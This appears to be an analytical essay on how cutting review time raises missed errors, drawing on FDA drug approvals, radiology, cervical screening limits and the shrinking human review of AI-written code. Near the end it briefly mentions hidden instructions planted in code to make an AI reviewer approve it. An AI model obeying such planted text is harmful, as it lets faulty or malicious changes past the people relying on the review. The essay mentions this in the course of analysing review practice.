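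They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and its standard error gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 32.

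The harm from rushed reviews may arise in the final stage, when the FDA settles the wording of the label, including doses and warnings. In a 2003 government inspection, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted outside advisers on fewer drugs once it had deadlines.

However, these drugs did not get less review time than the others. A drug approved in month twelve has been reviewed for twice as long as one approved in month six, possibly because its safety data were troubling. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a study of 222 treatments, shows that review length can be misleading. Treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety problems that other treatments had. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate, according to HealthDay. Both results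 could arise if drugs that are easy to assess pass quickly and worrying ones take until near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing pre-deadline approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the law existed, and the results pointed the same way.

FDA officials disputed the finding when an earlier version appeared in 2008. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a later study in which officials examined more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict black-box warnings or withdrawals. With only 30 warnings and 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The officials also concluded that nobody could have detected the problems behind these warnings and withdrawals from the evidence available before approval. If they are right, more review time would not have helped.

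Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around deadlines that no law imposes, such as the end of the year. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, nearly twice an even share, and approvals also rose at the ends of months. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but not in the West. Officials seem to have been trying to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, and the difference was larger in years when December was especially busy.

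The calendar should have little to do with how dangerous a drug is, so this is a better comparison than one based on the length of the review. But officials still choose which applications to finish before Christmas. Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies were timing risky applications to fall due in December, and found that US drugs due then had no more adverse effects than others. This is evidence against deliberate timing by companies, but it also counts somewhat against the main claim. If December reviews were worse, drugs due in December should have had more adverse effects, unless due dates were a poor predictor of approval dates. Some of the 20% may therefore reflect which drugs officials chose to finish in December.

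### Radiologists reading at double speed

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by setting the time directly. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues at a New Jersey hospital, using 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Five experienced radiologists read scans in their normal time, which averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds, and in half their normal time. They used their usual equipment, and another experienced radiologist checked their reports for mistakes.

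The radiologists made 6 major misses at normal speed and 16 when reading faster. Five of the 16 were in the simplest scans, so the extra misses weren't limited to subtle findings in complicated patients. If the radiologists read equal numbers of scans at each speed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because two of the five radiologists made more mistakes than their colleagues at both speeds, and misses by the same person aren't independent.

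The result is at least consistent with the detection curve. If there is no detection ceiling, halving the review time raises the share of errors missed from m to √m. Someone who normally misses 1% of errors would miss 10%, while someone who normally misses 50% would miss 71%. A rise from 6 misses to 16 would fit a radiologist who misses 14% at normal speed and 38% at double speed. If the curve holds, cutting time increases misses by the largest factor for the most thorough reviewers.

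In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview about the pilot, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study across several hospitals. Later, larger studies used ordinary records, and their results conflict. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes a review of 654 reports with errors, which found that radiologists had made the errors on shifts when they read more scans than usual. But a two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

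Differences in expertise may explain some of the disagreement. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises the argument that specialists who know a type of scan well read it both faster and more accurately. If so, fast readers can have good records even though each would do worse when hurried. The type of image probably matters as well. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on scans of the colon, says that quick reading may barely reduce accuracy on a plain X-ray but usually harms it on scans made up of many images. A 200-line code change whose parts depend on one another is probably more like the scans made up of many images.

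### The easiest decision to reach

| Case | Change in time | What happened | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (Frakes and Wasserman) | Hours per application roughly halved | Grant rate up 9 to 19 points | Obvious inventions that got a patent |
| Drugs near a legal deadline (Carpenter and colleagues) | Last stage of review squeezed | 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning | Risks missing from the label, or a drug too dangerous to sell |
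| Drugs in December (Cohen and colleagues) | Desk-clearing at the end of the year | About 20% more reported adverse effects | The same |
| Radiology (Keen) | Reading time halved | 16 major misses instead of 6 | Missed or misread findings, some in simple scans |

In all three fields, hurried reviewers let more through. They also seem to skimp on whatever takes longest, such as combining sources to show that an invention is obvious. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because a patent grant, a drug warning and a missed tumour are different things.

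Reviewers with less time let more through because of how their institutions work. Patent examiners must justify a rejection but not a grant. At the FDA, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an approval is visible output and immediately pleases companies and patients, while its harms may take years to appear. A radiologist who spots nothing reports a normal scan, and a technician who hurries through cervical slides passes them as normal. By the same reasoning, a shortage of time should produce wrongful refusals where refusing takes less work than approving, though none of these cases tests that prediction.

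At the online shop, as at the Patent Office, approving takes less work than objecting, since programmers can approve a pull request with one click but have to explain an objection. If the shop cut their review time, it should expect more approvals, and a rising approval rate wouldn't prove that the AI system's code was improving. The shop could require reviewers to record one test of the refund rule before approving. A programmer who ran out of time would then leave the change waiting instead of approving it, and the shop could see the delay.

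With AI output, the easiest decision is often to agree with the system. A bank employee who must write a justification to overturn an AI system's loan refusals, but not to uphold them, will probably uphold more of them when rushed, much as the pathologists who leaned further towards an AI estimate did when a countdown was running. Cutting review time could therefore lead the bank to turn away more good applicants while its losses on bad loans stay the same, and the problem would not appear in its accounts.

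## Cervical screening: a legal limit on review speed

In a Pap test, a screener at a laboratory searches a slide of cells from a woman's cervix under a microscope for early signs of cancer. If the screener finds abnormal cells, a senior specialist has to confirm the result. If the screener finds none, the laboratory usually reports the test as negative without anyone else looking at the slide, so signs that a rushed screener misses can go unnoticed for years.

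In November 1987, a *Wall Street Journal* headline described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the story with helping to bring about the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988. Before the law, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day, which leaves less than 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour shift.

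Cervical screening is similar to reviewing AI output, although screeners look for disease rather than an AI system's mistakes. Most slides are normal, and passing an abnormal one as normal is equivalent to missing an AI error.

### What the rule requires

The limit is in section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and 100 slides must take at least eight hours. Someone who screens for less time has a smaller allowance:

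maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8.

This is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory with a single slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes. But the rule limits average speed, so a screener can spend one minute on an easy slide and eight on a hard one.

Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum and not a target. The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. To judge accuracy, the supervisor uses a second review of at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative, completed before the results go out. These cases must include a random selection and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. The supervisor also reads the slides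 the screener found abnormal and compares the results.

Laboratories must also look for abnormalities they missed earlier. When a patient is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine any of her negative slides that it still holds from the previous five years. It must also compare serious findings with biopsy results and work out the reasons for any disagreement.

The laboratory must record how many slides each person examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours it took. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1992) also requires screeners to record slides they examined for other employers. Otherwise someone could examine 100 slides at one laboratory in the morning and 100 at another in the evening.

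The figure of 100 did not come from a study. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), told Paxton that the original numbers were chosen "without any scientific backing". She would base the limit on sensitivity, the medical term for the detection rate. If the goal was to find 95% of abnormal slides, and screeners achieved that at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. This is the detection standard of adequate review, which would require measurements that nobody had when the limit was set.

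The personal limits were supposed to make up for this, but Bredt estimated in 2010 that laboratories gave 95% to 99% of screeners the full 100. Some laboratory directors thought 100 was too many for anyone, while others thought some screeners would do better with more because they got into a rhythm.

### What inspectors found in one laboratory's log

The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the limit. In its inspection manual, CMS (2025) instructs inspectors not to accept one general limit for a whole laboratory. They ask how the supervisor chose each person's limit, what would change it, and which records show the six-monthly reassessment. They also check that the laboratory tracks slides and hours. Screeners should not know in advance which of their slides will get a second review, and re-examined slides count towards the second reviewer's own limit.

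CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) shows the rule in use at a laboratory in San Antonio. Inspectors checked one screener's daily tally for February and March and found that the screener had exceeded their personal limit on 32 of 47 days. The last column of the table applies the federal formula to the same hours.

| Date | Hours screening | Slides examined | Personal allowance | Federal allowance |
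|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 8.0 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| 13 February | 1.98 | 26 | 15 | 24 |
| 16 February | 7.77 | 89 | 62 | 97 |
| 20 March | 4.75 | 83 | 38 | 59 |
| 28 March | 5.0 | 48 | 40 | 62 |

On 28 of the 32 days, the screener stayed within the federal allowance and exceeded only the lower limit that the laboratory had set for this person. On three days, the log shows exactly 100 slides in exactly 8.0 hours, which may mean that the federal maximum had become a target. The inspectors give the personal limit as 7.5 slides an hour but calculate the allowances at eight, so their report slightly understates the excess.

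The inspectors also found that two supervisors had screened slides for about two months without individual workload limits or any record of their slides or hours. In a separate check, the inspectors re-examined five cases from 2023 and found a more serious abnormality in one than the laboratory had reported. A supervisor at the laboratory re-examined the case and agreed.

The 32 breaches could have been found from the screener's own tally. Bredt had described the same failure 14 years earlier, when he told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a screener going too fast. He would find the breach with a calculator, to the laboratory's surprise. The laboratory's forms made it easy to see whether anyone had passed 100 slides, but checking the hourly rate required a division. Laboratories have a good reason to do that division, because in Bredt's experience they have to rescreen every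 slide from any day on which a screener exceeded the limit.

### Counting slides that a machine has searched first

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out the 22 small areas that look most suspicious, called fields of view. The screener looks at these fields and must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. Otherwise, the screener can report the slide as negative. The FDA set a daily limit of 200 slides for this device, twice the usual limit. A rival device, the FocalPoint GS, shows ten fields and received a limit of 170.

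Both limits relied on clinical trials in which nobody screened for a full day at those speeds. Elsheikh, who chaired a task force on the subject for the American Society of Cytopathology, said in a presentation that the fastest ThinPrep screener averaged 4.2 hours of screening a day. The trial extrapolated that pace to eight hours and reported 230 slides a day. This assumes that λ, the speed at which a reviewer finds errors, stays the same all day and that the reviewer takes no breaks.

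The presentation also includes a calculation of how long a screener could look at each field when working at the approved maximum. Two hundred slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide takes about 48 seconds and using the computer takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

For several years, inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener viewed first through the machine and then in full. In 2010, at the request of CMS, the FDA clarified the rules:

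| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields the machine selected | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide, without the machine | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

If a screener examines N slides with the machine and fully reviews a share f of them, the count is N(0.5 + f). For 100 slides, 20 of them fully reviewed, the count is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70, which is also the most that the task force thought a laboratory's screeners should average per day. Under the federal maximum of 100, a screener who fully reviewed a fifth of slides could examine 142.

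The task force also recommended that screeners spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests. It said they should give a full review to at least 15% of slides, or to twice the share that turn out to be abnormal if that is higher.

The minimum share of full reviews closes a loophole in the weights. A screener who fully reviews 20% of 100 slides uses 70 slides of the daily allowance, while one who fully reviews only 5% uses 55. Because screeners decide which slides need a full review, those under pressure can fit in more slides by choosing fewer for it. Bredt reported that some people in the field objected to the weights for a different reason, arguing that a screener who has already seen the selected fields knows the slide, so the combined review should count as one slide rather than 1.5.

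### Three screeners speed up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known test of faster screening with the machine. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory, with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience, examined 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and then tried to work about 15% faster still for the last two. Colleagues rescreened every slide, which let the researchers estimate how many abnormalities the three had missed.

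| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported abnormal, as printed | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| The same, recalculated from the combined total (300) | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| The same, recalculated from the screeners' own totals (267) | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Abnormalities missed, as a share of all abnormalities | 3.8% | 7.0% |

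The paper gives inconsistent figures for the fastest phase. It reports that 8.3% of slides were found abnormal, down from 10.4%, and presents the drop as overwhelming evidence that faster screening finds less, with a probability of less than one in a thousand that chance would produce it. But it also gives 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 for that phase, which is 9.7%, and the individual screeners' figures in another table add up to 267, or 8.6%.

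The conclusion depends heavily on whether the total is 267 or 300. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50 if the total is 267, and about one time in three if it is 300. With 300, the study would provide almost no evidence that the screeners reported fewer abnormal slides. The paper's breakdown supports 300, because the three categories it lists for the fastest phase already add up to 268, and its definition of an abnormal slide includes a further category that the table leaves out. The printed percentages would fit about 3,600 slides in the last phase, but the three phases add up to 9,667 only if that phase had 3,107.

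The evidence on missed abnormalities doesn't depend on the number of slides. Rescreening found 11 misses at the usual speed and 21 in the fastest phase, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. An earlier study had found that rescreening catches only about 30% of misses, so Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled both numbers and reported that the difference then became highly significant. Tripling may better estimate how many abnormalities the screeners missed, but it can't strengthen the statistical evidence, because nobody observed the extra cases.

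In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had saved time by no longer glancing beyond the selected fields and by ignoring subtle signs that would normally have prompted them to examine the whole slide. Two used a timer to keep pace. The researchers had told them there was no quota, but they set themselves one. They worked so quickly that they sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they couldn't keep up the faster speeds routinely.

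The screeners had begun to demand more evidence before reporting a problem, as people did in the visual-search experiments when targets became rare. They seem to have stopped reporting the more doubtful cases of atypical cells, the mildest category of abnormality. At the usual speed, 48% of the women reported as having atypical cells tested positive for high-risk types of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. In the fastest phase, 59% did.

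That shift may have done less harm than it first appears. The screeners reported atypical cells in HPV-positive women about as often as before, on 3.3% of all 3,107 slides compared with 3.2%. Nearly all the decline was among women without the virus, whose atypical cells are less likely to lead to cancer. The study gives good evidence of how people cut corners when they speed up, but not of how many dangerous abnormalities they miss as a result.

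The researchers also did not assign slides or speeds at random. Each phase involved different patients, and the fastest phase always came last, when the screeners might have been tired from weeks of hurrying. The screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful. Mixing fast and normal days in a random order would have dealt with most of these problems, but not the effect of rechecking.

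In his presentation, Elsheikh describes a similar study by Levi and colleagues of three screeners using the FocalPoint device. As their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. This much larger drop makes it more plausible that speed reduces detection, but the study has the same design and therefore the same weaknesses.

By the 2010 count, the average workload of the screeners in Indianapolis rose from about 66 slides a day to 83 in the fastest phase. That was still just within the federal limit after adjusting for the 6.7 hours they spent screening. If the study is right about the effect of speed, a laboratory can comply with the law and still miss many more abnormalities than it would at a slower pace.

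### When AI cuts reading to half a minute

Newer systems use a deep-learning model to analyse a digital image of the whole slide and show the reader the cells it flags as suspicious. Xue et al. tested one of these systems in a randomised trial with slides from 1,920 women in China. Four doctors with one to three years of experience read every slide twice, once with a microscope and once with the AI system, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their median reading time fell from 175 seconds to about 30, and their sensitivity rose from 71.3% to 85.7% without more false alarms.

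Slower review is therefore not always better, but the trial doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because the Indianapolis screeners went faster with the same tool, while the doctors in China switched to a better one. On the detection curve, a tool that points out suspicious cells raises λ and may also raise the ceiling, so reviewers can find more in 30 seconds with it than in three minutes without it. The trial did not test whether the doctors would have found more in 60 seconds.

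ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that the AI system working alone had a sensitivity of 91.8%, about six points higher than that of the doctors who used it. The doctors must sometimes have dismissed abnormal slides that the system had correctly flagged. However, they correctly cleared 86.5% of normal slides, compared with 84.0% for the system. On these figures, a half-minute human review removed some false alarms but led to more missed abnormalities.

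The most useful figure for reviewers of AI output would be how often the doctors found an abnormality that the system had missed. The overall sensitivities can't show this, because the doctors may have caught a few such abnormalities while wrongly dismissing a larger number that the system had flagged. The doctors were also inexperienced and knew when they were using AI, and the researchers judged their answers against an expert panel rather than biopsies.

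Other studies also report that AI assistance saves time, but the amount varies. In *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025), assistance cut reading time from 218 seconds to 30. *A bibliometric analysis and visualization of trends in cervical cancer screening technologies* cites a study of another system, Genius Digital Diagnostics, which cut the average time per case only from 5.9 minutes to 3.2. Assisted reading therefore took about six times as long with one system as with the other, so a single limit for all AI-assisted reading would make little sense.

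The 2025 study also shows why laboratories might want to keep the human reader. In community screening, its AI system found about as many abnormalities as senior specialists, but it cleared 83.1% of normal slides, compared with their 90.1%. That difference would mean 700 more false alarms for every 10,000 healthy women.

### The limits that apply today

Federal rules contain no separate number for AI-assisted reading of digital slides. Under the eCFR text, laboratories that use automated or semi-automated devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions, so in practice the limit depends on each device's label. At the Chinese trial's speed of 31 seconds per slide, someone who did nothing but read slides would finish 116 an hour. Even if each counted as half a slide, that would be 58 an hour, nearly five times the federal rate of 12.5. The reader would have to slow down to 2.4 minutes per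 slide, which would eliminate most of the time saved.

A regulator could solve this by giving these slides a lower weight. At the federal rate, 31 seconds per slide corresponds to a weight of about 0.11. But a weight set from how long readers currently take would make their current speed the legal limit, much as the FDA did when it based its limit of 200 on the speeds in a manufacturer's trial. To choose a weight that protects patients, the regulator would need to know what readers miss at 30, 60 and 120 seconds per slide with the same system.

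States can set stricter limits than the federal one. New York's maximum is 80 Pap slides a day, but a laboratory director can raise it to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the general maximum to 100 and removing the director's option to increase it. This would reduce the minimum time per slide from 6 minutes to 4.8.

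Some of the proposed wording is stricter. A screener would need to spend eight hours examining slides to reach the 100-slide limit, whereas the current standard mentions an eight-hour workday. This is mostly a clarification, because New York already excludes breaks and other duties when it adjusts the limit for shorter hours. The proposal would also keep the sensible requirement that laboratories reassess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device.

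### Why inspectors can audit this budget

The slide is a convenient unit because a screener finishes one before starting the next, and two people counting the same day's work should reach the same total. When machines made it unclear what counted as one slide, inspectors using the same records began to disagree. The disagreement lasted several years, until a federal alert settled it.

Laboratories also have to store the slides, so an inspector who suspects that a screener missed something can re-examine the same slide, as happened in San Antonio. Without stored slides, the inspectors there could have found the breaches of the speed limit but not the abnormality that the laboratory had under-reported.

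The third ingredient is an outside inspector who can make the laboratory act on a breach. Keeping records appears not to be enough. The San Antonio log showed the screener exceeding the limit on most days over two months, and nobody there seems to have acted on it.

A limit that can be audited may still be set at the wrong level, and it is uncertain whether this one has improved detection. Moriarty told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons screening had improved since 1988. She is well placed to judge, but laboratories began following the limits at about the same time as they introduced the second reviews and five-year checks, and new methods of preparing slides and testing for HPV came later. Nobody kept a group of laboratories on the old system for comparison.

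The online shop already has something like the stored slides, since its software keeps every pull request and the time of each approval. But pull requests are a worse unit than slides, because one may change a single line and another thousands. If the shop limited programmers to a fixed number of reviews a day, they could most easily comply by combining several small changes into one large one. The shop also has no outside inspector, and nobody reads the approval log, so a programmer could approve 200 lines in two minutes every day for months without anyone noticing.

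## What review records show since AI began writing most of the code

A study by He and colleagues analysed the approval log of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The log covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

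The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and his colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by about half. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the data can't show how much of it AI caused. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

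### Where the extra work went

More people were also writing code, so the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from 19% to 84%.

These percentages make it look as if people reviewed less than before, but they reviewed more. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310:

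| What the pull request received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with a written comment rose by two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. This fits the study's finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Nearly nine-tenths of the additional pull requests were approved without a written comment or got no human review. The total number of pull requests with no human review grew ninefold.

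Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests, and the median one was 1.7 times as long, which gives roughly 3.6 times as many lines per reviewer. This estimate is shaky because a few huge changes can contain much of the code, and the median doesn't reflect their size. The average length rose only from about 247 lines to 288, which implies 2.4 times as many lines per reviewer.

If reviewers' hours had stayed the same, the time available to review each line would have fallen to between 28% and 42% of its earlier level. Excluding the changes that nobody reviewed, and assuming they were of typical length, it would have fallen to between 36% and 55%. The actual figure is unknown because the log doesn't include review hours.

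### Why reverts stayed flat

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner review had let many more errors through. AI-written changes didn't seem to need more repairs either. In the week after merging one, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. The author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so activity rose overall without a noticeable shift toward fixes.

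Perhaps much of the earlier human review found few errors, so the company lost little by reducing it. That would fit the Microsoft studies in which review comments were seldom about defects. Alternatively, counts of reverts and quick fixes may miss harm that is slow or hidden. A revert happens only if someone notices an error, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. AI may well have led people to choose repair more often by making it easier.

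The measure of follow-up fixes is also crude. It counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, so it misses later fixes and fixes by colleagues. Authors followed 45.5% of pull requests with a fix within a week, so a few extra fixes could easily go unnoticed.

He et al. estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. This may be a sign of trouble, but they can't tell whether developers were fixing old errors or new ones. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which makes bug fixes easier to identify and may account for some of the increase.

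Even if human review had been quite good at finding errors, the expected rise in reverts would be small. Suppose that reviews with a written comment find half of all errors and silent approvals find none. Then 80.5% of errors would get through before the change (1 − 0.39 × 0.5) and 89.5% after it. That 11% relative increase would raise a revert rate of 3.0% to only 3.3%, and an automated reviewer that independently found 15% of errors would cancel out the increase. The flat revert rate therefore doesn't show that human review was useless, because better automated review could have hidden the loss.

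Even if the share of faulty changes stayed flat, three times as many errors would reach customers once the number of changes had tripled.

To separate the two explanations, the company would need to trace errors back to the changes that introduced them, however late they surfaced. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a bug fix, finds the earlier commit that last changed the same lines, and identifies the pull request that contained it. The method often identifies the wrong change, such as one that only tidied the code. When Yang and colleagues had an AI model check 1,168 of these matches, it rejected 37%.

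The company could then compare error rates after a commented review, a silent approval and no human review. If human review was adding little, similar changes should have about the same error rates even after a year or two. A gap should open over time if skipping review does harm that is slow to appear. The company presumably lets its safest changes skip human review, so to make the comparison fair, it could choose at random which of the changes eligible for automatic approval get a human reviewer. If errors eventually appeared in 5% of the unreviewed changes and 4% of the reviewed ones, the company would need about 6,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its average rate over the study, it handled that many in about two months.

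### What review timestamps measure

Many software companies track "review time", which they usually calculate from when a pull request was opened, first commented on and merged. Suppose a programmer at the shop opens a pull request for the refund change at 4 p.m. on Monday. A colleague looks at it at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, reads for six minutes, posts a question and leaves the window open until noon. The programmer answers at 3 p.m., and the colleague reads for four more minutes and approves the change at 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

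| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Opening to approval | 41 hours |
| First comment to approval | About 23 hours |
| Window open on Tuesday | 2 hours |
| Reading | 10 minutes |

The 41 hours consist almost entirely of waiting, and waiting can grow while reading shrinks. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review lengths, the average time from submission to decision is

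1 / (m − n) hours,

where n is the number of changes that arrive each hour and m is the number a reviewer could finish in an hour. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per change can finish six an hour. If four arrive each hour, the average change waits and gets its review in 30 minutes. If arrivals rise to seven an hour and the reviewer speeds up to eight minutes per change, the average becomes two hours. "Review time" has quadrupled, although each change gets a fifth less attention.

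Something similar may have happened at the company. He and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge, which is the time within which nine in ten pull requests finished. For pull requests that had a human review with comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and it was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell. Reviewers still had a backlog, but the company was sending them a smaller share of its changes.

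After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 15% longer than others to get their first human review, and about 20% longer from that review to the merge. Reviewers wrote 9% more comments on AI-written changes but didn't ask for more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign of greater engagement. The extra comments support that interpretation, but the 20% alone could equally reflect reviewers who were slower to return to the conversation.

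*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Before AI reviewers arrived, the time from opening to decision ranged from 5.4 to 10.4 days per thousand lines of code across three groups of projects. At the old inspection limit of 200 lines an hour, someone could read a thousand lines in five hours, or 2% to 4% of that time.

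After AI agents began reviewing, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines in projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually, and by 4.5 days per thousand lines in those that had moved quickly to agents. It didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers. Dividing by length can exaggerate the gains, because a longer change that waits just as long for a decision counts as faster. AI agents did tend to take part in reviews of larger changes in the two groups that sped up. But fewer reviews lasted over two days, a measure that doesn't depend on length, so at least some of the gain was probably real.

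Decisions seem to have become faster partly because people did less of the inspection. In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with a single short comment. One human reviewer responded to the summary of a bug fix by writing, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change.

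Zhong and colleagues conclude that faster review did not bring better review. They judged quality by warning signs in the process, such as missing descriptions or very large changes, and did not count the errors that got through. Reviews involving AI had more warning signs mainly because the same reviewer often handled at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that assigns an AI reviewer to every pull request will trigger that warning however good the reviews are.

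### Comments and approvals as signs of scrutiny

Comments, like timestamps, are an imperfect measure of how much reviewing took place. In a survey of 239 reviewers by Rahman and colleagues, people ranked running the code higher and writing feedback lower among the activities that took up their time when the change was AI-written. If a programmer tests the refund rule for ten minutes, finds nothing wrong and approves it without commenting, the company's log would count that as a silent approval. Some of the decline in comments could therefore reflect a change in how people check code. That change is a less likely explanation for the ninefold rise in pull requests with no human review.

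*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew. The rate was far lower still for code from accounts that run fleets of AI agents. This is weak evidence that people examined each change less closely, because wordier code also lowers comments per line.

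Studies of public projects disagree about whether people are reviewing AI-written code more or less often. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. People often took part by giving the agent further instructions. Agarwal and colleagues followed a different set of projects over time and found that the share of merged AI-agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones, by early 2026.

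In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who examined the code in 40% of agents' pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. An organisation checking whether its review is adequate is safer counting the developer as the author, since the developer may share the misunderstanding that led to an error.

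### AI reviewers in place of human time

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues, without new data, that organisations should stop requiring human review of most changes. He says AI agents can already find defects, enforce standards and explain code more cheaply than people can. He also considers human review of AI-written code a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up with the volume and so approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives an illusion of assurance. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, and whenever an agent reports uncertainty.

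He also responds to several objections. An AI reviewer may miss a defect without expressing any doubt, so he suggests using several different models and training them to abstain when unsure. A reviewer that resembles the model that wrote the code may have the same blind spots, so he proposes specialised security reviewers. He concedes that someone could hide instructions in the code telling the AI reviewer to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

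AI review costs so little that the decision to use it is easy. The harder decision is whether to drop the human reviewer afterwards. Suppose that an AI reviewer catches half of the errors in the shop's changes, and that ten minutes of human review, at a cost of $15, would find 60% of what remains. With one change in five faulty and $5,000 at stake, the human review prevents an expected loss of

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $300.

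Even if the programmer and the AI reviewer tended to miss the same errors, and the programmer found only 10% of those the AI missed, human review of the refund rule would prevent $50 of loss. For the internal label, where an error costs $50, human review prevents at most $3. On these figures, human review costs more than it saves when an error would cost less than about $250. Monperrus is right about changes like the label, but the refund rule needs a human reviewer unless the AI reviewer is extremely good.

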